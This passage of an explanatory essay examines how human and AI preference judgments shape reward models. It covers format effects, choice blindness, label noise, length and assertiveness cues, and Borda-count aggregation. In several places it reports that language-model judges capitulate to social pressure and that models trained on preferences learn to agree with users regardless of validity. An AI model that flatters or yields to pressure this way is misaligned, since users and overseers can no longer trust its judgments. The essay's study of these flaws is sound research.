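The first gamble gets the higher rating and the second gets the higher price, although the values this person places on money and on the chance of winning don't change. An analyst who fitted a weighted sum to both sets of answers would report that the weights had changed. So procedure invariance can fail for someone with stable values if the analyst has the wrong model of how they turn values into answers. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to recover values from behaviour, but it gives no special status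 to the weights from choices, because the analyst still has to find out how people combine the attributes in each task.

### Scores and comparisons of AI answers

AI developers face the same question when they decide whether to have annotators compare answers or score them one at a time. The two formats differ in the kind of response and in whether the annotator sees an alternative, so the prominence effect and Hsee's effect could both affect the results.

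Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, compared the formats using four language models as judges. They first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, while keeping the facts and any errors unchanged. The rewriting flipped the judges' preference about 35 percent of the time in pairwise comparisons, but only about 9 percent of the time when the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect.

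Scoring also produces many more ties than comparison, so this does not necessarily mean that scores are the better measure of quality. In a separate test with answers that followed all of their formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave identical scores in 85 to 93 percent of cases but called a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of pairwise comparisons. Those answers deserved a tie, because the judges had been told to consider only the formatting. But a coarse scale is insensitive to small differences of every kind. Suppose two answers are both worth 5.1 and an assertive tone adds 0.3 to one of them. A judge who gives whole numbers will score both as 5, while a judge who compares them will pick the assertive one. The scores would also miss a useful extra fact that added 0.3.

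Tripathi and colleagues partly answer this objection. They also paired answers that followed all three formatting instructions with answers that broke one, two or three of them, and made the worse answer more assertive. The pairwise judgments became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, but the scores remained about as accurate as before, so scoring was not just insensitive. However, breaking one instruction out of three is a large fault, and the result may not hold for subtler ones. In a leaderboard test, making the three lowest-ranked models' answers more assertive moved those models up a lot when judges compared answers and less when they scored them.

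#### The same test with people

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both formats from human annotators as well as from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model. The annotators scored answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of them, with "equal" as an option. Bansal and colleagues then converted the scores into comparisons, so that an answer with a 5 beats an answer with a 4, and checked whether the two formats agreed:

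| Scores and comparisons | Humans (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Disagreed about whether it was a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Favoured opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats disagreed in about 60 percent of cases, but this sounds worse than it is. In three quarters of the human disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two times in three.

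Some of the disagreement would have occurred even if the format had stayed the same. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth annotator's pairwise judgments with the majority of three others and found only 62.7 percent agreement, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs in the same format. When two of them disagreed, one had called a tie and the other had not in 63 percent of cases. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether a difference is big enough to count, however annotators are asked.

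The annotators' criteria themselves also changed with the question format. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the answers marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. An analyst would infer a positive weight on density from the comparisons and a negative one from the scores.

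Whether human judges compared or scored answers also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. Human judges compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The small model won 33.9 percent of the time without a reward model, 39.2 percent with the one trained on scores and 45.1 percent with the one trained on comparisons. But when the judges scored the answers separately, the reward model trained on scores did slightly better, with a gain of 5 points compared with 4.3.

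Bansal and colleagues conclude that each format favours the reward model trained on the same format. But when people gave scores, the gap was only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance with 553 instructions. It is safer to conclude that the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared when people gave scores. Even so, a developer who both trains and tests with comparisons would see an improvement of almost 6 points that users reading one answer at a time might not notice.

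### Annotators who defended the wrong choice

In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give each person the photograph he or she had rejected, and asked for an explanation of the choice. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

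In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset that developers use to train reward models. After some of the choices, a new page showed only the answer they had picked and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed only the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

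Wu sorted the 200 explanations by which answer they fitted, using language models as raters and then checking their classifications by hand:

| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Noticed the swap | 9% |
| Fitted the answer the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

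Wu argues that annotators' preferences are less stable than reward modelling assumes. The swaps are weak evidence for that, because they happened after people had chosen. Someone can pick the better of two answers for good reasons and then fail to notice a moment later that it has been swapped, or notice that something is off and not bother to say so. More of the explanations fitted the original choice than the swapped one, so many people seem to have remembered why they chose. The 91 percent figure is not an error rate for training data, because annotation platforms don't swap answers and they record the original choice as the label.

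The experiment is much stronger evidence about explanations. In a fifth of the swaps, people gave reasons that applied to an answer they had rejected. So a developer who asks annotators to justify their choices afterwards can't assume that the justifications describe what drove those choices. Like Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, this casts doubt on people's reports of their own weights, but it doesn't make the weights inferred from their choices any more or less accurate. But Wu cites an experiment in which people who had been misled about which face they chose later tended to choose in line with the false choice. That supports Slovic's view, since it suggests that people work out what they like partly from what they think they chose.

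To learn whether the original choices were stable, a researcher has to ask again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier verdicts. They favoured the same answer 68 percent of the time. With so few repeats, the true figure could be 11 points higher or lower. That is well short of what a gold standard would need, even though the participants were judging answers to their own questions. The format had not changed, so the instability has to come from noise or from preferences that people construct afresh each time.

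#### Language models as annotators

Wu tested whether language models would do better, using 15 models that were mostly a generation or two old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3. Each model compared two answers, and Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the one it rejected. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 percent. The models could reread their first reply, which made the task easier than it was for people. When that reply contained only a letter and no reasoning, four models accepted the claim far more often; DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent.

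Social pressure had a larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen but said the other was much better and the model should reconsider. The median model gave in 91 percent of the time. If models like these replaced human annotators, the results would still depend on how the question was worded.

#### Training on flipped labels

Wu's last experiment tested how much unstable choices would affect a reward model. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in about 160,000 human comparisons, then trained two small networks on them, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers fell by half with 16 percent of labels reversed for the smaller network, and with 33 percent reversed for the larger one. Yet the smaller network's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only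 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30 percent.

The logit model predicts much of this damage, which Wu presents as something the usual accuracy test fails to reveal. If a share s of the labels is reversed at random, an answer that really wins with probability p appears to win with probability p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. In the worked example, reversing 30 percent of the labels lowers answer A's apparent win rate from 69 percent to about 58 percent and shrinks the utility gap from 0.8 to 0.31. A is still ahead, and accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead. Random reversals therefore act like a higher temperature, which mostly shrinks the weights without changing their proportions.

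The harm appeared when Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random answer, and at 50 percent they were no better. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks still rose with the number of answers. This happens with any scorer, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of two. Developers therefore can't use a rising score as evidence that the answers are improving.

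Errors that follow a pattern did more damage than random ones. When Wu reversed the labels of the 30 percent of pairs that were closest in score, the smaller network disagreed with the uncorrupted version on 40 percent of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random. Reversing the 30 percent with the widest gaps produced disagreement on only 23 percent. Real choices are probably least stable on close pairs. In the three-day retest, people repeated 73.9 percent of the preferences they had called "much better" and 58.6 percent of those they had called "slightly better", although with 75 pairs that difference could be chance. But unstable annotators are much less harmful than Wu's reversals. Someone who can't decide between two similar answers will pick each about half the time, so the reward model learns to score them about equally, whereas reversing every close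 pair trains it to score the slightly worse answer higher.

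## Features that are unmeasured or occur together

Premise 6 is that the analyst measured every attribute that mattered, or at least every one that tends to occur together with the attributes in the model. This is almost never true of written text. Longer AI answers tend to contain more facts, headings and caveats, and an analyst can count words much more easily than check facts.

### How one attribute takes the credit for another

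Suppose a reader cares about thoroughness, with a weight of 1, and doesn't care about length at all. Ratings are the simplest case, because a linear model applies:

rating = 1 × thoroughness + 0 × length + noise

Longer answers are usually more thorough. If thoroughness rises on average by 0.7 for each extra unit of length, we can write it as 0.7 × length + rest, where the rest is unrelated to length. Substituting this gives

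rating = 0.7 × length + rest + noise

An analyst who measures only length will therefore find a weight of 0.7 on something the reader doesn't care about. Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. With one omitted attribute, the fitted weight is

true weight + (weight of the omitted attribute × slope)

where the slope is how much the omitted attribute changes with each unit of the measured one. The bias can also reverse a sign. If a reader gives length a weight of 0.3 and mistakes a weight of −1, and longer answers contain an extra 0.5 mistakes per unit of length, the fitted weight on length is −0.2. More ratings won't help, because they only estimate the wrong number more precisely.

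A logit model also gives length undeserved credit for thoroughness, but it shrinks the weights as well. The part of thoroughness that length doesn't predict adds to the noise, and noisier choices produce smaller weights. If that part follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 across pairs of answers, the fitted weight on length is about 0.6 instead of 0.7. An omitted attribute therefore shrinks the weights in a logit model even if it is unrelated to everything the analyst measured, whereas in a linear model such an attribute would leave them unchanged on average. The shrinkage affects all the weights about equally, so it mostly cancels out of trade-off ratios, but the undeserved credit for length still distorts them.

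A weight of 0.7 on length is still the right weight for predicting ratings as long as longer answers remain more thorough, but it gives the wrong prediction when somebody pads an answer.

Agreement with the user is a real example. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far AI answers agreed with claims that users had made, and whether the claims were valid. They did this for three datasets of human comparisons. The figures are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one:

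| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When a user is correct, an answer that agrees with them is also correct, so if agreement is measured but validity is not, the inferred weight on agreement includes some of the preference for accuracy. This seems to explain part of the overall preference for agreement, which was stronger than average for valid factual claims in all three datasets. It can't explain the Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims, where voters favoured agreement most. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, people may prefer agreement for the right reason, but a model trained on their choices may still learn to agree in general.

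Measuring the omitted attribute solves the problem in principle. If the first analyst graded thoroughness too, the weights would be 1 and 0. But when two attributes nearly always occur together, few choices show the effect of one without the other. If they correlate at 0.95, an analyst needs about ten times as many choices to estimate either weight as precisely as if they were unrelated. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had this problem with 15,000 comparisons and 24 features, two of which were explicit and implicit agreement with the user. The effects of those two were so hard to separate that the paper calls their estimates possibly unreliable. Some analysts get only a single weight for several attributes combined. In *Dataset Featurization* (2025), one of the largest weights belongs to the feature "is longer and more detailed", so it is unclear whether people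 wanted the detail or the length.

### Cues and the qualities they stand for

Often neither the analyst nor the reader can see how thorough an answer is. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar medicine has to judge the answer from *cues*, such as its length, its headings and how confident it sounds. In the *lens model*, people see the qualities they care about only through cues like these. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the model for perception, and Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical judgement in 1955.

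A positive weight on length can therefore arise in at least three ways. Here are three readers who each compare an answer with another that is one unit longer. For the second and third readers, a unit of length adds 0.7 to an answer's total. The percentages are how often they pick the longer answer:

| Reader | Typical longer answer | Padded answer | Padded answer, when the reader knows both are equally thorough |
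|---|---|---|---|
| Values thoroughness and can see it | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| Values thoroughness and judges it by length | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| Likes long answers | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Ordinary comparisons produce only the first column, in which the three readers look almost the same. The first reader's weight on length is purely the analyst's error. Length does influence the second reader's choice, but as a sign of something else, and only the third reader values length itself.

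### Assertive answers and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how badly a cue can mislead people. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In some cases a hidden instruction told the model to sound uncertain, and in others to sound authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked the answers that contained factual errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked a sample themselves:

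| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the uncertain answers, but less than a tenth as many in the authoritative ones. Across the three tones, the answers that were wrong more often also seemed more accurate.

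The exact figures are not very reliable, because the researchers checked 300 answers across five writing styles, so each percentage is based on about 60 answers, and they knew what they were testing. Asking for uncertainty also changed more than the tone. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent, and the uncertain answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

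Later experiments with other models support the general finding. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people trusted an answer less when its explanation included a phrase like "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) had people answer questions before and after seeing an AI's answer. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy by 6 percentage points and their confidence by 11. When they also saw how confident the AI was, accuracy rose by 7.5 points and confidence by 16. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), the wording also matters a great deal, so assertiveness probably has no single weight.

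These experiments measured what people believed, not which answer they preferred. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall quality score, but they note that good answers may strike people as more assertive. In a separate analysis, they inferred how much each kind of error lowered the quality scores. Refusals had the largest weight, and factual errors had a much smaller one. An error that people fail to notice can't lower their scores, so the small weight on factual errors doesn't show that people care little about facts.

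The results also cast doubt on correcting for omitted attributes by having annotators grade accuracy and adding their grades to the model. If the grades depend partly on tone, some of the weight on "accuracy" belongs to tone. Annotators' grades also depend on their overall impression. Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for a different question, and annotators marked these as less factual than the others, although being off-topic doesn't make a statement false.

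### Text measures and perceptions in the PRISM study

Chen and colleagues found that the difference between measured and perceived attributes matters for judging self-reports. Their study compared 1,396 people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI responses, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Each participant held a few conversations, each of which began with up to four models answering the same prompt.

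Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each response. Seven were meant to match attributes in the survey. For "factual and informative", for instance, they counted numbers and capitalised words. The survey had left out the other five, including length. Length had a weight of 5.56 points per standard deviation, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt. Lists and headings had a weight of 1.93, while refusals and disclaimers lowered the rating by 2.14. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference. When participants later compared two responses from the same model, the weight on length was only 1.84.

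People perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, but the count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relationship with that perception. People may have used length as a cue for these qualities, or longer responses may really have been more informative. Nobody independently checked the responses for accuracy, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who called an attribute important also gave it more weight in their ratings. The answer depended on how they measured the attribute:

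| Measure of the attribute | Average increase in its weight, in rating points, for people who gave it higher priority |
|---|---|
| The text feature designed to match it | 0.08 |
| All twelve features, combined to predict how people perceive it | 0.42 |
| How other participants perceived the model that wrote the response | 0.93 |

The first figure could easily be due to chance, and an analyst with only that measure would probably report that people don't know what they value. But people who said they cared about creativity, for example, tended to rate models higher if *other* people found those models creative. When the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute, the 0.93 fell to −0.06, so the result doesn't come only from some people preferring better models.

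This is good evidence that poor measurement can look like poor self-insight. It doesn't show that perceptions are the right level for measuring attributes, because the third measure also averages over many people, which removes noise, and describes whole models instead of single responses. Models that scored well on one attribute also tended to score well on the rest.

People could also be accurate about concrete features they mentioned unprompted. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their other conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities among the surveyed attributes didn't predict the weight on length at all. To learn how long a user wants answers to be, a developer would therefore do better to ask about length than about conciseness in a list of abstract values.

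### Weights for one person

The weights above are averages over everyone. To test whether they could estimate weights for individuals, Chen and colleagues randomly split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the person's weights separately from each half. If the weights were reliable, people with a high weight on length in one half would also have a high weight on it in the other. The average correlation between the halves was 0.021, almost zero.

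A statistical model of the PRISM ratings found stable differences between people for five of the twelve features, above all length. In the three-day retest described earlier, however, people's milder preferences were so inconsistent that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left them out when testing models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should find out whether annotators have stable preferences before personalising models to them. Even stable differences are hard to detect in PRISM, because the median participant had only six conversations. When Chen and colleagues simulated participants with stable differences of the estimated size, the correlations between the halves were at most 0.044. If three conversations give a correlation of 0.044, the standard formula for lengthening a test implies that it would take roughly 260 conversations to reach 0.8.

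Personal information likewise did little to improve prediction. A model that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8 percent of response pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information, such as a person's written feedback from other conversations, raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model with no personal information raised it by 1.11. These results are for ratings rather than choices. They are also for the short responses of late-2023 models, and today's longer answers might reveal more about each person. Even so, six conversations are a poor basis for telling someone that they are wrong about their own priorities.

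### Which difference gets the credit

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State, probably for its small classes and not because it comes earlier in the alphabet. People make this inference easily, but nothing in a Bradley–Terry model supports it. Suppose answer A is one unit more accurate than answer B and two units longer, and someone chooses A. With the usual penalty on large weights, a model fitted to that choice gives length twice the weight of accuracy, only because the answers differ twice as much in length.

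More choices help, but modern preference models describe each option with thousands of numbers, which means many different sets of weights fit a short list of choices equally well. Wojtowicz and colleagues reduced the possibilities by having a language model list plausible reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condense them into ten named attributes, such as privacy and social harmony for moral dilemmas, or emotional depth and humour for films. The language model then compared options on each attribute, and a Bradley–Terry model turned those comparisons into scores. For each attribute, the researchers found the combination of the 4,096 numbers describing an option that best predicted its score. A person's preference model could put weight only on those ten combinations.

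One study had 450 people judge moral dilemmas and 449 choose films, with 20 choices each. One of three groups did nothing else. After each choice, the other two groups saw three inferences a model would draw from it, such as that they love emotional films. One of these groups could keep or delete each inference, and the other could move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

| Change | Gain in predicting held-out choices: dilemmas | Films |
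|---|---|---|
| Ten named attributes instead of ten random combinations | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding corrections by keeping or deleting | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding corrections on the five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Ten combinations chosen only because they captured the most variation between options predicted choices about as well as the named attributes for films, and only somewhat worse for dilemmas. This weakens the evidence in the first row, because the named attributes may not be the ones people used.

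The corrections are better evidence because they improved on a model that already used the named attributes and the same choices. They helped in three of the four cases, mostly when the model had few choices to learn from. In those cases, people's statements about their weights contained information missing from the weights inferred from their choices. The corrections may also have helped because people who had just confirmed that they love emotional films then chose more of them. People's approval is not a good test of a profile, because they preferred the corrected profile in all four cases, including the one in which the corrections didn't improve prediction.

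AI answers are probably a harder case. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived fifteen attributes for them, such as conciseness, structure and depth, but didn't test these on people. The attributes captured only 6 percent of the variation between answers, compared with about 15 percent for dilemmas and films, and they overlapped with each other much more.

A cheaper approach is to have an AI guess the reasons. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o infer which features had probably led annotators to each choice. Like the guesses of Nisbett and Wilson's outside observers, such guesses probably rely on common theories about what sways people.

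### Varying one feature at a time

The standard way to separate attributes that occur together is to run an experiment that varies each one independently. This is easy in a conjoint survey, where the researcher can pair any price with any feature, but hard with text, because making an answer longer also adds content.

Language models can rewrite an answer to change one feature, but they tend to change others as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever change it was asked to make. In one test, the researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model's score for one such review rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, which wrongly suggested that the opening vowel had lowered the score. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a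 vowel again. The score stayed at −5.6, because both rewritten versions were free of typos. When they compared rewrites with rewrites of rewrites in this way, the apparent effect of length on the scores from several real reward models shrank considerably.

The method assumes that the accidental changes are the same in both directions. That is plausible for typos but less so for length, since a model has to invent material to lengthen an answer and choose what to cut to shorten it.

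*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to make pairs of answers for people to judge, exaggerating one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness). On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36). In the reward model's training data, when only one answer had jargon, annotators had picked it 54 percent of the time. Jargon's correlation with people's choices was lower in the controlled pairs than in the training data, as one would expect if annotators had been choosing those answers for something else that occurred with jargon.

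But even these pairs differ in more than one respect. In the published example, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long one also mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, so it is more specific and more technical too. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people noticed the exaggerated features more than they would in ordinary answers, which would make the weights from the experiment wrong for ordinary reading.

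The same difficulty arises in other rewriting experiments. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) is about how language models distort the certainty of a text when they rewrite it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), chatbots that tailored their answers to the user or used a warmer tone also changed the length or readability of their answers. The effect of tailoring was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for length or readability, but the adjustment could not show which of the changes had mattered.

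Statistical adjustment can also remove too much. If an analyst measures length but not thoroughness, and subtracts 0.7 for every unit of length to correct for "length bias", thorough answers, which tend to be longer, lose credit they deserve. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that preference data can make it impossible to tell an irrelevant feature from a relevant one, no matter how many comparisons there are.

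To learn why annotators favor longer answers, a developer could have experts check both answers in each pair and show the experts' verdicts to half of the annotators. If the weight on length is much smaller in that half, the annotators without verdicts were using length to judge quality. If the weight is the same, annotators probably like longer answers, or the longer answers contain something useful that the experts weren't asked to check.

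## When reward models misstate what people value

A developer who trains a reward model doesn't have to name attributes or choose their weights. The network processes both answers in full, and the annotators usually see only those two. This avoids some of the failures described so far, but others carry over directly from the annotators' choices into the scores.

| Failure | Does it reach a reward model trained on pairs? | Why |
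|---|---|---|
| Unequal noise | Yes | Score gaps shrink on topics that annotators find hard to judge |
| Decoys and compromises | Mostly not | A separate pair has no third answer, although earlier pairs can have a similar effect |
| Overlooked options | No | Both answers are on the screen |
| Skipped text | Yes | Annotators miss late errors, so late errors cost too little |
| Thresholds and dealbreakers | Partly | A network can fit a threshold, but a single score per answer can't reproduce a cycle |
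| Way of asking | Yes | Comparing answers side by side makes small differences in tone count for more |
| Attributes the analyst didn't measure | Partly | The network has the whole text, but can't separate features that nearly always occur together |
| Cues mistaken for quality | Yes | The choices show the influence of the cue, and nothing marks it as a mistake |
| Annotators with different values | Yes | Everyone's choices go into one score |

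A network is more flexible than a weighted sum, so it can represent thresholds better. The weighted sum predicted that readers who refuse any medical answer with a wrong dose would accept one if it were eight paragraphs longer. A network can give such answers a low score at any length, provided the comparisons it learns from include some long answers with wrong doses.

The same flexibility lets the network learn where annotators stop reading. It can score early and late errors differently, whereas a weighted sum with one weight for errors would treat them the same. The network will then predict the annotators' choices better because it reproduces their inattention more exactly.

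### Errors of order and errors of size

Suppose three answers are really worth 3, 2 and 0. A reward model that scores them 1.5, 1 and 0 makes an error of size, because the order is right but the gaps are too small. One that scores them 2, 3 and 0 makes an error of order.

When a developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for how much this selection changes the frequency of any behaviour. The formula depends on the scores only through each answer's rank among the original model's answers.

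Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes. The developer maximises

average reward − c × divergence

where the divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the original one, and c is the penalty coefficient. Write p(A) for the trained model's probability of giving answer A, and q(A) for the original model's. The divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the trained model's answers.

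To find the best probabilities, move a tiny amount of probability, ε, from answer B to answer A. The average reward rises by ε × [r(A) − r(B)], where r is the score. The penalty rises by ε × c × [log(p(A)/q(A)) − log(p(B)/q(B))]. At the optimum these two changes are equal, since otherwise a further move in one direction would help. Rearranging gives

p(A) / p(B) = q(A) / q(B) × exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / c]

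Training multiplies the original odds between two answers by the exponential of their score gap divided by a coefficient, c. When c is 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4 and a gap of 1 multiplies them by 2.7. Two reward models that rank every answer identically can therefore produce different trained models.

If all the gaps are too small by the same factor, the developer can easily compensate by weakening the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues point out that halving its coefficient has the same effect as doubling every score. An error that varies between topics is harder to correct. In the earlier example of birthday greetings and drug interactions, equally important differences in quality produced gaps of 2.2 and 1.1. If the original model gives the better and the worse answer equally often, then after training with a coefficient of 1, it gives the worse greeting 10 percent of the time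 and the worse medical answer 25 percent of the time.

With a coefficient of 0.2, the share of the worse medical answer also falls to just 0.4 percent. Errors in magnitude therefore do the most harm when the penalty is strong, or when the developer adds the score to another quantity, such as a length penalty or a second reward model's score.

Benchmarks for reward models mostly test whether they rank answers in the right order, not whether the gaps between their scores are the right size. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model that scored best on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of this kind, produced the weakest model when used for training. Errors in the size of the gaps may not fully explain this result, because training also leads to answers unlike those in the benchmark.

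### One score for people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences annotators' choices but isn't in the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is the clearest example. The paper proves that if annotators compare every pair equally often and the reward model can give each answer any score, the scores rank answers by the average share of comparisons each one wins. This is the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which a candidate gets a point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

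They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Training on their choices removes information that a minority badly needs. Here is a version with three groups, three answers and invented values, in which everyone picks whichever answer they value more:

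| | Share of users | Essay tips | Deadlines | Pell Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income students | 55% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle-income students | 25% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Low-income students | 20% | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Average value | | 2.10 | 2.25 | 3.05 |
| Average share of comparisons won | | 55% | 62.5% | 32.5% |

The answer about deadlines wins 45 percent of its comparisons with the essay tips and 80 percent of those with the Pell Grant answer, an average of 62.5 percent. A fitted Bradley–Terry model gives it the highest score, 0.21, compared with 0 for the essay tips and −0.63 for the Pell Grant answer. Yet a majority prefers the essay tips to either alternative, and the Pell Grant answer has the highest average value. The model predicts that the deadlines answer will beat the essay tips 55 percent of the time, but the actual figure is 45 percent.

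A better fit to the same comparisons wouldn't recover the average values. If the low-income students valued the Pell Grant answer at 3 instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but its average value would be 1.65, the lowest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone. They also show that if people's differences from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the scores rank answers by average value. The example doesn't meet this condition because students differ far more about Pell Grants than about deadlines.

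Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If 20 of the 55 percent who like essay tips best pretended to like deadlines least, essay tips would score highest.

#### A third answer that reverses the result

If the developer leaves the Pell Grant answer out of the dataset, essay tips beat deadlines 55 to 45 and get the higher score. A fitted Bradley–Terry model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but its scores depend on which answers annotators compared.

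Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. They simulated a population in which three fifths prefer blue to red and red to green, and two fifths prefer red to green and green to blue. They drew 2,048 comparisons from this population, trained a reward model on them, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to name a favourite colour. When the comparisons covered only red and blue, the trained model nearly always said blue. When they also covered green, it nearly always said red, although three fifths of the population still preferred blue. If five such people vote on every pair of colours, red gets seven votes, blue six and green two.

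One prompt with one-word answers shows that the reversal can happen, but not how often it happens in real training. Responses from the same model often include near-copies, which could make the reversal more common. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), adding similar options can change the winner under a Borda count. In the college example, a second copy of the Pell Grant answer would raise the average for deadlines to 68 percent and leave the average for essay tips at 55 percent.

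Researchers disagree about how far these results apply. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that reward learning can go against the majority even when annotators compare all pairs equally often. But *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that reward learning follows the majority if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Developers collect many datasets that way. Even then, a reward model generalises across similar pairs that different people have labelled, which probably brings back some of the averaging.

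### Other ways to combine preferences

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with a *maximal lottery*, which can be defined through a game. Two players each name an answer, and the one whose answer more people prefer wins by the size of the majority. The maximal lottery is the mix of answers that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. In the simulation, a model trained this way output blue whether or not green was included. When the preferences formed a cycle, it output each colour about a third of the time, whereas a model trained the ordinary way output one arbitrary colour.

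The drawback is that a bare majority can determine the outcome alone. In the college example, the lottery always picks essay tips, which have the lowest average value of the three answers.

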